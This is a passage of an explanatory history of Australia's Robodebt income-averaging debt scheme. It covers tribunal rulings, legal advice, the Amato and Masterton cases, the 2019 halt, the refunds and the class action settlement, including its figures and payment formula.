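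Kyrou reports the Royal Commission's finding that the secretary was not told about the adverse decisions, but treats the two departments as one. The finding cannot be true of DHS after February 2018. At DHS, Musolino's assurance that the ruling did not matter was a bigger obstacle than the poor reporting system.

The Administrative Review Council, an expert body outside the departments, monitored the federal system for reviewing government decisions until it lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget. It might otherwise have noticed the pattern, and Kyrou thinks it would probably have recommended publicly that the scheme end. The government could have ignored that recommendation too, but the public would have known about the rulings.

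Carney lost his tribunal post in 2017. Crikey describes the fate of the AAT and the Council as part of a broader attack by the Coalition government on the tribunal's independence. Other members made almost all of the 431 decisions, so Carney's departure does not explain why the rulings did not spread.

### A lack of reviews, or a failure to act on them

Some evidence suggests a shortage of review capacity. Carney noted in 2018 that, before Robodebt, about seven per cent of data-matching discrepancies became debts. With about 300,000 discrepancies a year, that is roughly 21,000 debts. Robodebt raised about 180,000 a year, nearly nine times as many. At 13,000 decisions a year, the tribunal would have needed 61 years to hear an appeal against every Robodebt, even if it had done nothing else.

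The tribunal had room for more Robodebt appeals, which made up only about one per cent of its first-tier social security work. Most people who might have appealed never reached the tribunal, at least partly because of obstacles inside DHS. More review officers would have shortened the wait and helped some individuals, but adding tribunal members would have made little difference while so few people applied.

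The evidence for a failure to act is stronger. By May 2017 DHS had Carney's ruling, its own lawyers' view that the ruling contained no legal error, and a list of similar decisions. It would have learned little from further appeals. It could have stopped averaging for everyone, including people who had never opened the first letter, without requiring any of them to appeal.

Most of the harm could probably still have been prevented when Carney made his decision. In late January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts from the OCI. By the end of the scheme, about 433,000 people had unlawful debts. Some of the difference comes from the manual programme of 2015 and 2016. Much of the rest must have come after Carney's decision, because DHS had suspended averaging for many unfinished reviews until August 2017. DHS used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts it raised in the financial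 years 2017–18 to 2019–20.

The two problems reinforced each other. Because so few people appealed, DHS could lose those appeals and still collect nearly all the money it expected, as it would if it cancelled or recalculated one debt in a thousand.

### The government's defence

DHS was right that AAT decisions set no binding precedent. If a department changed a national programme after every first-tier loss, it could end up following contradictory decisions.

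The Royal Commission concluded that officials had duties even when a ruling did not bind them. Social security law required the secretary to have due regard to relevant AAT decisions, so the government could not treat them as important only to one person's debt. The Commission also read the directions in Carney's decision as clearly banning averaging in that case. In its view, DHS had openly or tacitly accepted that such rulings were legally correct, but followed them only as far as was convenient.

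The government also argued that DHS used the best information available and recalculated debts when people supplied their records. DHS did recalculate many debts, including those of the six complainants in Glenn's report. Musolino made a legal version of this argument to Leon, saying that administrative law had long allowed a decision-maker to rely on the best evidence available at the time.

The Royal Commission replied that the phrase "best evidence available" has no particular legal status, and that the test was whether the evidence could support the decision. If DHS had only an annual income total, it had no evidence of fortnightly income. Recalculation also did not help people who had lost their payslips.

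Carney criticised the government for refusing to argue its legal case in public. According to LSJ, nobody had answered his analysis with a contrary legal argument. A 2018 article in Austaxpolicy noted that the government denied acting without legal authority but offered no counter-argument. The government had passed up two good opportunities to make one, first when Carney asked for submissions and then when it could have appealed.

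The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy's conclusion that so much hardship and distress "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions", or appealed them to a court.

### Recommendations 20.1 to 20.4

Four of the recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal with the way rulings got lost:

- **20.1:** Services Australia, as DHS is now called, should identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials in both departments.
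- **20.2:** Its lawyers who advise on first-tier decisions should receive training on when to recommend an appeal or refer a case to DSS, on their duties as a model litigant, and on the obligation to pay due regard to the tribunal.
- **20.3:** DSS should have its own system for identifying significant decisions and bringing them to its secretary's attention.
- **20.4:** The body that replaced the AAT should publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or affect policy.

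The Australian Government accepted all four, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then, Services Australia had begun circulating a quarterly newsletter on tribunal and court decisions, and DSS had started giving its secretary monthly litigation reports.

Publication is probably the most useful of the four measures because it does not depend on officials choosing to pass on bad news. Training and internal reports would have helped less in 2017 and 2018, when the chief counsel had the key tribunal decision and advised that nothing was wrong.

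All four measures also depend on somebody appealing. Carney considers the wider reforms of the tribunal necessary but "quite insufficient" for correcting systemic errors, because so few wrong decisions reach it.

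## 2018 to 2019: the Federal Court cases and the halt

By the end of 2018 Robodebt had run for more than three years, and no court had considered whether averaging was lawful. DHS did not appeal when it lost at the tribunal, and recipients who won there had nothing left to appeal. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), judges had interpreted older versions of the law on welfare debts, but no court had examined the current sections in detail.

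Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, bypassed the tribunal by helping recipients sue the Commonwealth directly in the Federal Court for a declaration that its demand for money was unlawful. It brought two such cases in 2019, first for Madeleine Masterton and then for Deanna Amato. When the first began, DSS already had a law firm's draft advice that averaging was unlawful.

### The Clayton Utz draft

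Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, and an article by Carney in April 2018 strengthened her doubts. She had asked to get outside advice, but DSS had refused. According to the Attorney-General's Department, her branch manager, Allyson Essex, came to share her concerns and ordered the advice in July 2018 while acting in a more senior job. Anne Pulford, one of the two DSS lawyers who received the instructions, had advised against averaging in 2014 and then defended it as a last resort in 2017.

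Clayton Utz, a private law firm, emailed DSS its draft advice on 14 August 2018 that DHS could not lawfully issue debts by averaging annual tax data. The Canberra Times reports Essex's evidence that she told a deputy secretary about the advice and that he replied, "it's legal - it's really clear that it's legal". She also said she had discussed the advice with Nathan Williamson, a senior DSS official, whose evidence differed from hers.

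DSS left the advice in draft, which made it easier to treat as unfinished work that required no action. It became public only in November 2022, as Robodebt Royal Commission's *Exhibit 1-0129* (2022), still labelled a draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that both departments either finalise a draft within three months or record why they had not. Under that rule, DSS would have had to do one or the other by mid-November 2018, a year before the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

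### Madeleine Masterton

Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, had received modest Centrelink payments on and off while she studied and worked part-time. She got her debt letter in mid-2018 and began her case early the next year. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) puts the debt at $40,000, but that figure probably has an extra zero. Unlawful debts averaged about $4,070 per person across the scheme, and so large a debt is hard to reconcile with modest payments.

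On 27 March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, advised that Masterton had a "very good" chance of winning. DHS dropped her debt and avoided a hearing on averaging.

Because courts exist to settle live disputes, a judge might see no purpose in ruling on the method once DHS had cancelled a debt and returned any money it had taken. The recipient had nothing more to gain for herself. Test cases were therefore hard to keep going, and the stronger a recipient's evidence that she had reported her income correctly, the more easily DHS could reduce her debt to nothing before the hearing.

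Matthew Roser, formerly DHS's general counsel, told the Royal Commission that Masterton's sworn affidavit had made her account of her income more credible. According to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised the official response to doubts about legality as "hunker down and wait to be sued". Masterton had already reported her income to Centrelink at the time, as had most people with averaged debts, but those people had no lawyer to prepare an affidavit from their reports.

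DHS recognised that the case mattered. The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibit list includes a "Significant Issues Report" on Masterton for the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which had received no such report about the tribunal's rulings. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, a minister said that Senate inquiries had been unable to get the March advice and that it emerged only through the Royal Commission. The minister also referred to 76 other occasions on which the government had recalculated debts, though it is unclear how many of the people affected had gone to court.

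### How DHS calculated Amato's debt

Amato's debt came from the Employment Income Confirmation version of the scheme, in which a compliance officer had to take a manual step before averaging. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives an unusually complete account of it.

Amato worked for a Melbourne hospitality company during the 2011–12 financial year and began full-time study in February 2012. She reported her fortnightly earnings and received $2,882.20 in Austudy for the period from 4 April to 26 June. She moved house in about October 2014, a few months after her last Centrelink payment, and had no duty to give Centrelink her new address.

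DHS sent its first letter to Amato's old address in September 2017. A second came back marked "return to sender", but DHS kept writing there. On 27 February 2018 an officer ran a provisional calculation and phoned Amato three minutes later, leaving a message. The next morning an officer left another message and, 53 minutes later, decided to raise the debt.

The calculation had three steps:

1. Divide the $24,811 on her tax record by the 366 days of the financial year, which gives $67.79 a day.
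2. Multiply by 14 to get an assumed income of $949.05 a fortnight.
3. Replace her reported earnings with that figure in each fortnight from 21 March to 26 June, and add up the differences in her entitlement.

The result was $2,924.28, about $42 more than all the Austudy she had received for those months. The officer had included a fortnight for which DHS had paid her nothing. A penalty raised the bill to $3,215.38.

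On 3 September 2018, 20 days after Clayton Utz sent DSS its draft, the government took Amato's entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She found out from her accountant in January 2019. When she phoned DHS the next month, an officer did a "quality check", removed the extra fortnight and left the averaging in place. The new total was $2,754.82, including the penalty. On 4 April, eight days after the government's lawyers advised that Masterton would probably win, DHS demanded the remaining $1,116.71, which included interest. Amato agreed to pay in instalments.

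She filed her case on 6 June 2019. In July, without telling her, DHS used its legal powers to ask her former employer and her bank for records. The employer replied within a week. DHS could have made that request before raising the debt.

On 21 August, 11 weeks after Amato sued, DHS decided that she had been overpaid by $1.48 and waived it. The same review found that DHS had underpaid her by $482.83 in one fortnight and $3.81 in another, leaving her underpaid by $485.16 overall. DHS's letter mentioned only the $1.48. A week later, DHS returned her tax refund and the $60 she had paid in instalments.

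### Why the case survived the refund

Amato had also claimed interest for the nearly one year that the government held her tax refund, and returning the refund did not settle that claim. To decide whether she was owed interest, the court first had to decide whether the government had been entitled to take the money, which depended on whether averaging could establish a debt. The interest eventually came to $92.

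Her lawyers attacked each stage of what DHS had done:

- **The demands for payment** were unlawful because an annual total gave the officer no rational basis for deciding that she owed anything.
- **The penalty** was unlawful because there was no debt to add it to. She had also not refused a legally binding request for information or knowingly or recklessly misreported her income.
- **The seizure of her tax refund** was unlawful for the same lack of a debt, and because the law required the government to seek a repayment arrangement first. DHS had not managed to speak to her.

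A possible objection to the first claim was that a debt arises automatically whenever someone is overpaid, so it might not matter how an officer reached the figure. In response, Victoria Legal Aid relied on *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a 1982 case in which the court rejected the government's argument that such a debt required no official decision. The court held that an official had to determine that a debt existed before recovering it. Amato's lawyers argued that the official also needed a rational basis for that decision.

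Amato's lawyers then pointed to DHS's instructions, which let officers treat the averaged tax figure as "suitable information" about a person's income, but not the person's own earlier reports unless DHS had verified them. An officer who followed the instructions therefore had to set aside the only fortnightly figures on the file. The lawyers also noted that Parliament had allowed averaging for a few specific purposes, none of which applied to Amato, and had given DHS ample power to get the real figures. If the court did not accept that the decision had to be rational, their simpler fallback argument was that no debt existed.

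### The Solicitor-General's opinion

In September 2019, while Amato's case was waiting for a hearing, the Solicitor-General advised that the scheme was unlawful. The Solicitor-General is the government's most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General, so departments would find this advice much harder to dismiss than a law firm's draft.

| Advice | Date | What followed | Time until the halt on 19 November 2019 |
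|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton Utz draft | 14 August 2018 | DSS left it in draft | 15 months |
| Australian Government Solicitor on Masterton's case | 27 March 2019 | DHS dropped her debt and kept averaging | Almost 8 months |
| Solicitor-General's opinion | September 2019 | DHS stopped raising debts from averaging alone | 7 to 11 weeks |

Legal advice alone probably does not explain the halt, because the first two pieces of advice had not stopped the scheme. By November the government also faced a hearing in early December, in a case it had failed to end by refunding the money. The Solicitor-General's opinion probably made it clear that the government would lose.

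### Robert's account and Leon's

Stuart Robert, who became the minister responsible for DHS in May 2019, and its secretary, Renée Leon, gave the Royal Commission conflicting accounts of those weeks. Leon said she presented the Solicitor-General's findings to Robert and he dismissed them. Robert portrayed himself as having obtained the advice and acted on it. According to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023), he said he took the opinion to Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, "within two hours".

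Robert also complained that officials had not briefed him in writing, and the Goulburn Post quotes him calling this "simply unconscionable". If he is right about the briefing and the two hours, much of the delay happened before the opinion reached him. But that would not answer Leon's claim about how he reacted when she raised it.

From mid-2019 Robert defended the scheme in several interviews, although he said he had already asked for the Solicitor-General's advice. He told the Royal Commission that until the advice arrived he had only a personal opinion, which might be wrong, and that a cabinet minister had to hold "the cabinet line".

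Although a minister can reasonably wait for advice before abandoning a policy, the Royal Commission objected that Robert had gone "well beyond" supporting one. According to the Goulburn Post, he had made factual claims about the debts' accuracy using statistics "which he knew could not be right". When the Commission published its findings in 2023, Robert still described himself as the minister who "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme.

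Robert was the minister when the averaging stopped, and he may well have moved quickly once he accepted the advice. But when he took the job, DSS had already held the Clayton Utz draft for nine months, and the advice on Masterton's case was two months old. Leon had been secretary throughout that time, so the dispute between them over a few weeks in late 2019 does not explain most of the delay.

### The order of 19 November

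Amato's lawyers filed their submissions on 11 November 2019. Eight days later, an internal email told Centrelink staff to stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone (Carney, 2019). From then on, DHS needed further evidence that someone had been overpaid. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that the government confirmed it had made the change after receiving advice about the ongoing legal challenges.

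The order applied to new debts and did not cancel existing ones. It also covered only debts based solely on averaging, so it did not clearly apply to debts that DHS had calculated using payslips for some fortnights and averages for the rest.

### The consent orders of 27 November

On 25 November, about a week before the hearing was due, the government wrote to the Federal Court and conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. It agreed to pay the $92 in interest. Two days later Justice Davies made orders both sides had accepted, including that the government pay Amato's legal costs.

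The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported the narrow reasoning in the orders. The officer had no material capable of showing that Amato owed the amount claimed, so the decision that she did was irrational in the legal sense and the demand for payment was invalid. Without a properly established debt, the government had no basis for the penalty or for taking her tax refund.

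The declaration bound only Amato and the Commonwealth. It did not cancel anyone else's debt or order any other refund. Because the government had conceded, Davies did not have to hear and reject its best case for averaging. This made the outcome a weaker precedent than a judgment after a full hearing, which the government had avoided throughout.

The reasoning in Amato's case applied to any debt for which DHS had only an averaged annual figure, because it did not depend on her job, her course or her missed letters. Victoria Legal Aid concluded that all such debts were unlawful and that the government should set them aside and refund the money. It said people who had given Centrelink payslips or bank statements were unlikely to benefit, since DHS might have had a lawful basis for their debts.

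For the time being, people with averaged debts had to act for themselves. Victoria Legal Aid advised them to phone Centrelink, ask for written details of how it had calculated the debt, stop their repayments and request a refund. The law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action. The declaration Murphy made in that case applied to every group member, but it came more than 18 months after the one in Amato's case.

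## 2019 to 2022: cancelled debts, refunds and the first settlement

The Amato orders of November 2019 dealt with one debt. Services Australia, formerly DHS, had raised hundreds of thousands of other debts with the same defect. It began refunding them in July 2020. In September 2022, it paid most of the people who had lost money a further sum in place of interest.

### How much the government had claimed and collected

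The most reliable totals come from the evidence that Murphy used in the class action. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about $751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. The other 52,000 had paid nothing towards debts of about $268 million. Services Australia had to refund the $751 million and write off roughly $1.01 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the write-off was the unpaid balance of debts that people had started to repay.

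Several other figures are in circulation, and most of them measure something different:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1.763 billion | Face value of the averaged debts |
| $1.2 billion | Refunds, cancelled debts and the 2021 settlement, as Gordon Legal added them up in 2020 |
| $751 million | Repayments that the government collected on averaged debts |
| $720 million or $721 million | Earlier figures for the same repayments |
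| $707.9 million | Refunds paid by 2 December 2020 |
| 470,000 | Debts that the government conceded in 2020 (one person could have several) |
| 648,000 | Everyone in the class action, including people whose debts did not use averaging |

Gordon Legal announced the $1.2 billion figure on the day the class action settled, adding the $112 million settlement to $720 million in refunds and about $398 million in cancelled debts. The figure for cancelled debts was far too low, and the government had promised both the refunds and the cancellations months earlier. Murphy still did not think the announcement was misleading, because he did not see the government's promise as unrelated to the case.

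The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* refers to a "$1.8 billion compensation package" paid between 2020 and 2022. People received less than half that amount in cash. Most of the $1.8 billion must be the face value of the debts, including amounts nobody had paid. The refunds returned people's own money, and the only compensation beyond the refunds was the $112 million settlement, which also had to cover legal costs.

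### Finding the averaged debts

On 19 November 2019, Services Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It promised to contact people whose debts it had raised using "only income averaging" and advise them about freezing repayments while it reassessed the debts, but it did not offer refunds.

Services Australia first had to identify the people affected. As Commonwealth Ombudsman, Manthorpe (2021) examined this process in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* and criticised the agency for not having marked people's records to show how it had calculated each debt.

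Staff therefore had to go through the records by hand. Software also did some of the clean-up, according to an agency document on Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website. A system trigger could remove income entries from a person's record and leave a task open for staff to complete. Murphy called the clean-up "a huge Commonwealth program", though he did not state in his judgment how many staff were involved. The cost of the clean-up is part of the roughly $971 million that the government spent on the scheme.

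Manthorpe thought Services Australia should have frozen recovery of every debt under the programme, because it could not quickly tell which debts relied on averaging. It could then have resumed collecting a debt once staff had confirmed that it did not rely on averaging. The agency did not do this, and it also failed to write immediately to everyone with a debt under the programme.

It was particularly slow to freeze debts that recipients had "agreed to". Manthorpe saw a risk in relying on such agreement. For example, Ms C, the student with several casual jobs, had agreed only that her annual totals were correct, but the system used them to calculate a false debt.

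A freeze did not always help either. Some people had arranged their own regular payments, and the agency should have done more to tell them they could pause these. Others could not get an advance on their benefits because of a debt that the agency already considered legally insufficient. Fleur Hawke, a single mother of two, told the Federal Court that she had lost access to advances while repaying a debt and had turned to payday loans to buy essentials.

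### The decision to refund

On 29 May 2020 the minister, Stuart Robert, announced that the government would refund all repayments on debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, along with any interest and recovery fees. On 1 July the government added that it would reduce averaged debts to zero where the person had paid nothing.

In its defence to the class action, filed in February, the government no longer disputed that averaging lacked a legal basis, but it denied owing anyone restitution. It continued to deny this after the refunds began.

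Murphy could not know why the government had changed its position on refunds, but thought it reasonable to infer that the class action had played a part. The timing supports this inference, because Robert announced the refunds six days before mediation began. By then the government had held the Solicitor-General's opinion for about eight months without offering a general refund, so legal advice alone had apparently not been enough to prompt one.

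The decision was generous to people with partly averaged debts. If DHS had calculated a debt using payslips for 20 fortnights and averages for the other six, Services Australia refunded everything the person had repaid, including the part that the payslips supported. This spared staff from dividing each debt into valid and invalid portions, but it also meant, oddly, that someone who had found payslips for every fortnight got no refund, while someone with the same overpayment who had lost a few payslips could get all their money back.

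Even after a refund, the government could still raise a new debt for the same period if it had proper evidence. Manthorpe recommended that Services Australia either explain this to people or say publicly that it had no plans to raise new debts. He was also concerned about the evidence it might use in future, because bank statements show pay after tax and staff had to estimate the gross amount. He recommended that staff not rely on such an estimate alone unless the person expressly confirmed that it matched their fortnightly earnings.

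### Who got their money back, and who was still waiting

Services Australia began writing to people on 13 July 2020 and paying them on 27 July. Many former recipients had to supply bank details first. The refunds were not taxable, and the ATO's *Update on tax treatment of Services Australia income compliance program refunds* (2020) advised people not to include them in their tax returns.

By 2 December 2020 Services Australia had refunded $707.9 million, or 94 per cent of what it owed, at an average of about $39 million a week. Murphy used $707.9 million as the total refunded at the time of the settlement, which the parties had reached in principle on 16 November. The agency repaid the remaining $43 million more slowly, with only $15.8 million of it paid by 13 April 2021 and about $27 million outstanding. By then it had also cancelled the debts of 50,518 of the roughly 52,000 people who had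 never paid anything.

The programme did not cover some people, including those who had appealed to the AAT and lost in decisions that relied on averaging. Services Australia had not found a way to refund them, probably because the tribunal's decision had replaced its own. The group cannot have been large, since only about 114 first-tier decisions accepted averaging, but its members had followed the official process for disputing a debt. Manthorpe recommended that the agency keep looking for a way to refund them.

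The programme also excluded averaged debts from before July 2015. Manthorpe recommended that Services Australia check for averaging whenever someone asked it to review an older debt, and cancel any portion based solely on averages. He did not propose a search for such debts. This remedy was narrower than the one for Robodebts, where a single averaged portion led to a refund of the whole debt.

Staff seem to have kept finding averaged debts for years. A freedom-of-information request on Right to Know quotes an instruction for staff to refer any they found to a policy team. Services Australia had supplied the instruction in answer to a Senate question in 2024. It covered averaged debts from before and after July 2015. It does not show how many remained, but the agency evidently did not assume the clean-up had caught them all.

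### What was left to argue about

Gordon Legal had started the class action on 19 November 2019, the day the averaging stopped. Katherine Prygodicz was the first applicant, and a sixth joined in July 2020. The two sides settled on 16 November 2020, the day the trial was due to begin. The government agreed to pay $112 million without admitting liability. It also consented to a declaration that the averaged debts were invalid, which gave people a legal right to rely on if the refund programme missed them or a later government ended it.

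The main claim was for unjust enrichment, which required the group members to show that the government had gained money at their expense, in circumstances that made it unjust to keep it. Murphy thought most of those who had repaid averaged debts had good prospects. He expected an Australian court to follow *Woolwich*, a 1992 House of Lords decision that entitles people to recover money they paid because a public authority unlawfully demanded it.

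The government's main defence was that some of these people really had been overpaid, so it could keep that part of the money. Murphy thought this would probably fail. If someone owed a genuine debt, the government could establish it properly and give them a chance to appeal. It had filed no evidence of such debts for anyone except the applicants.

By the time of the settlement most people had their money back, so the dispute was largely about interest. The government argued that nobody had a right to repayment until it set their debt aside, which it began doing only after July 2020. On that view it would have owed very little interest. Murphy doubted the argument, because a decision made without legal power is invalid from the start.

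Two barristers, Fiona Forsyth and Eugenia Levine, tested the settlement on the group members' behalf at the court's request. They estimated the interest on $721 million at three possible rates:

| Annual rate | Held for one year | Held for two years | Held for three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8% (five-year bonds) | $13.0m | $26.0m | $38.9m |
| 5.5% (average Federal Court rate) | $39.7m | $79.3m | $119.0m |
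| 9% (return on the government's Future Fund) | $64.9m | $129.8m | $194.7m |

Murphy considered 5.5 per cent the most likely interest rate, which put the claim between $40 million and $119 million. The $112 million settlement was a good result as payment for interest, because it was near the top of that range and group members avoided the risk of losing.

Whether the settlement was a good result overall depends on the other claim, for negligence. The applicants argued that the government owed recipients a duty to take care when it calculated and collected debts. They wanted damages for the resulting stress, anxiety and stigma as well as for the money. Murphy thought they would probably fail to establish that duty. Courts had refused to impose such a duty in earlier cases, partly because people could already appeal against welfare decisions. The review system therefore weakened negligence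 claims over Robodebt, even though it had not stopped the scheme.

A further weakness in the claim for distress was that courts do not usually award damages in negligence for distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric condition. The applicants had filed no medical evidence of such a condition, and their barrister said they were not claiming for psychiatric injury.

### Four categories of group member

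The settlement sorted people according to how DHS had calculated their debt and whether they had lost money by it. Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) sets out the rules:

| Category | Debt | Approximate number | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Averaged, and the person repaid nothing | 52,000 | Debt cancelled, no payment |
| 2 | Averaged, and the person repaid some or all of it | 381,000 | Refund and a settlement payment |
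| 3, eligible | Averaged, then recalculated from payslips or bank statements; the person had repaid more than the new amount | 13,000 | Settlement payment on the excess |
| 3, ineligible | As above, but the person had not repaid more than the new amount | 202,000 together with category 4 | No payment |
| 4 | Never averaged | 202,000 together with ineligible category 3 | No payment |

Gordon Legal estimated that category 4 alone had about 170,000 members. It also thought around 100,000 people had more than one debt, so a person could be eligible for one debt and ineligible for another.

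### How the payments worked

Services Australia calculated simple interest on each repayment, from the day the person made it to the day they got the money back:

Interest = amount repaid × annual rate × days held ÷ 365

The agency calculated interest on refunds using the Federal Court's pre-judgment rates, which changed over time but averaged about 5.5 per cent. For someone who repaid $2,000, close to the average of $1,971, and got it back two years later, the interest would be $2,000 × 0.055 × 2 = $220. It also allowed two days for each refund to reach a bank account, which would add 60 cents.

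People who repaid in instalments received interest on each one from the date they paid it. Someone who paid $75 a fortnight for a year ($1,950 in total) and received a refund a year after the last instalment would have earned about $159 in interest. Eligible people in category 3 earned interest only on the amount they had repaid above the correct debt, and only until the recalculation. Someone who had repaid $3,000 when the correct debt was $800 would have earned interest on $2,200.

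The agency then scaled everyone's interest up or down so that the payments used up the whole fund:

Payment = person's interest × (fund available ÷ total interest for all registered members)

The fund came to $101.7 million after costs. If total interest had been $79.3 million, as in the barristers' two-year estimate, the multiplier would have been about 1.28 and the person who repaid $2,000 would have received about $283. The real multiplier depended on how long the government had held the money and how many people registered, since each person who did not register left more for those who did. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) records that the agency had money left over after the interest and shared it out in proportion, so the multiplier was above one.

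### What people received

The court approved $8.4 million in legal costs. That left $103.6 million, an average of about $263 for each of the roughly 394,000 eligible people, before the cost of distributing the money. By 2022 total deductions had reached $10.3 million, so the average would have been about $258 if everyone had registered.

The costs were much lower than the maximum of about $16 million that Gordon Legal had told group members to expect. Murphy appointed an independent costs expert, who rejected much of the assessment by the firm's own consultant. For example, the consultant had allowed $2.66 million for reviewing government documents, although the firm had recorded only about $244,000 of time on it.

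Murphy also refused to approve a further $4.2 million in advance for answering group members' questions, because nobody could yet know how many would call. The government objected to paying for these calls out of the settlement, since most would come from people who were getting nothing. Murphy thought it "more than a little rich" for the government to complain about the cost of fixing a problem it had caused.

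Most people received less than the average. According to Services Australia, about 44 per cent of payments were $100 or less and three-quarters were $300 or less. About 5 per cent were over $1,000, and 1 per cent were under $1.

The formula compensated people only for the time they had been without their money. Jordan Chadwick told the court that the government had taken about $11,000 from her tax refunds towards a $16,000 debt, and that she had worked three jobs while studying. Debt collectors had phoned her every day, including in the days after her father's suicide. The government later refunded the $11,000 and cancelled the rest. Under the formula, at 5.5 per cent, she would have received about $605 before scaling for each year the government held the full $11,000, and nothing for the calls or the extra work.

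### KPMG's checks and the search for group members

Services Australia distributed the settlement itself. Murphy noted that this was unusual, because a class action defendant does not normally decide which of its opponents should be paid. He relied on two safeguards. Gordon Legal had to be satisfied with how the agency categorised people, and the accounting firm KPMG independently checked the agency's work at the government's expense.

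KPMG tested random samples of the categories and the payment calculations. It also reviewed the computer system, decided disputes that people could not resolve with the agency, and had to report to the court after the payments. The checks were limited because KPMG worked from the agency's records and looked at only a sample of them. They were still a considerable improvement on 2016, when DHS sent out debts with no meaningful human check.

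The agency also searched for people much more carefully than DHS had when it was asking them for money. It checked whether they had opened their myGov messages and posted a letter if they had not. When letters came back, it looked for newer addresses in other government databases and the debt collectors' records, and tried to phone before writing to a new address. It then sent two text messages and advertised on radio and social media. If a bank rejected a payment, staff tried twice to phone the person before writing.

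According to Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme*, a later summary of the process, the agency finished categorising people in October 2021 and notified them in November. Most people did not have to do anything because the agency already had their bank details from a current benefit or the earlier refund. Those who needed to supply details had until 11 February 2022. The agency completed the payments in September 2022, though in 2025 it was still advising people who had registered but not been paid to check their bank details (*Robodebt class action settlement*).

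### The 202,000 people who received nothing

The settlement released the government from further claims about the same matters by everyone who had not opted out of the class action, including about 202,000 people who received no money. These people made up almost a third of the group, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

Harold Baeck, a welder, may have been one of them. He told the court that Centrelink had claimed about $3,200 from him. He spent around six months collecting records from job agencies and small businesses, and Centrelink then reduced the debt to $400, which he paid. If the original figure was based on averaged income, he belonged in the ineligible part of category 3, because he had not repaid more than the corrected debt. The settlement gave him nothing for the months he spent correcting the error.

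The lawyers for these people argued that illegality had "tainted" even the debts that DHS had calculated from payslips. Recipients had handed over their payslips only because the government had threatened them with an averaged debt or already raised one. Forsyth and Levine accepted that this argument was weak, but said the claim still had some value. They thought it unfair to make people give it up for nothing without a fresh chance to opt out. They wanted the same chance for the 52,000 people in category 1, who had also received no money.

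Murphy admitted that the point had troubled him, but he gave several reasons for approving the settlement. The debts of the 202,000 were based on accurate information about their earnings. DHS could lawfully demand that information, so even if the tainting argument succeeded, the government could probably have raised the same debts again. These people could expect to win at most interest on money the government had collected too early. Gordon Legal had tried to negotiate something for them, but the government had refused. They could have got more only by going to trial, where Murphy thought they would probably lose.

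His answer on opting out is less convincing. He said group members had already had a chance to opt out, with a deadline of 29 June 2020 for most of them. But the lawyers themselves had worked out only that month that the group contained different categories, and they first set them out in a court document on 1 July, two days after the deadline. People deciding whether to leave could not have known that they were in a category with little prospect of payment.

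He had stronger practical reasons for refusing to give everyone a second chance to opt out. It would have meant writing to about 254,000 people and delaying the payments by up to a year, which would have hurt people with good claims. Some people with several debts might also have opted out by mistake and lost money they were due. As a compromise, he allowed the 680 people who had filed objections to opt out. The release also did not stop anyone from challenging a debt on other grounds, such as an error in the calculation.

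The settlement's release may, however, have stopped people from suing for personal injury. Murphy left that question to any later case, but he assumed when he approved the settlement that the release would prevent such claims. The release applied to people in every category, including those who received a few dollars in interest.

### Murphy's view that it was a blunder

Jennifer Miller objected that the settlement would let the ministers and senior officials responsible escape accountability. Her son, Rhys Cauzzo, had died by suicide in January 2017 after debt collectors pursued him for $27,603.39. She had been unable to find out from the government whether his debts were based on averaging. Other objectors wanted a trial or an apology. Murphy replied that the court could not order an apology and that a trial was unlikely to achieve a better result.

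In August 2020 the applicants had sought exemplary damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, alleging that ministers and senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy rejected their first version of the claim as too vague, but allowed a more detailed one in September. Another judge, Michael Lee, refused the government permission to appeal, although he questioned whether the applicants' lawyers had a reasonable basis for some of the allegations.

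Murphy accepted that if the applicants could establish negligence and prove that officials had knowingly continued an unlawful scheme, it would be a textbook case for exemplary damages, but he doubted that they could prove it. He thought those in charge should have realised that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

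This was Murphy's prediction of how a trial might have gone, based on limited evidence. Neither side had planned to call the ministers or senior officials as witnesses, so the applicants' case depended on government documents. Murphy had not seen all of these and relied mainly on the extracts in the applicants' written submissions, assuming that they had chosen the most damaging ones. The government was still handing over documents as the trial approached, and the two sides disputed which ones it could keep confidential. The law also required him to take into account how serious the allegations were.

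On that evidence his caution was reasonable, but it made the settlement look better. If officials had known the scheme was unlawful, the group members had given up a claim worth much more than one for interest. The Federal Court set aside its approval of the settlement in 2026, after the Royal Commission had uncovered far more about what officials knew.

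## 2022 to 2026: the Royal Commission and the accountability of officials

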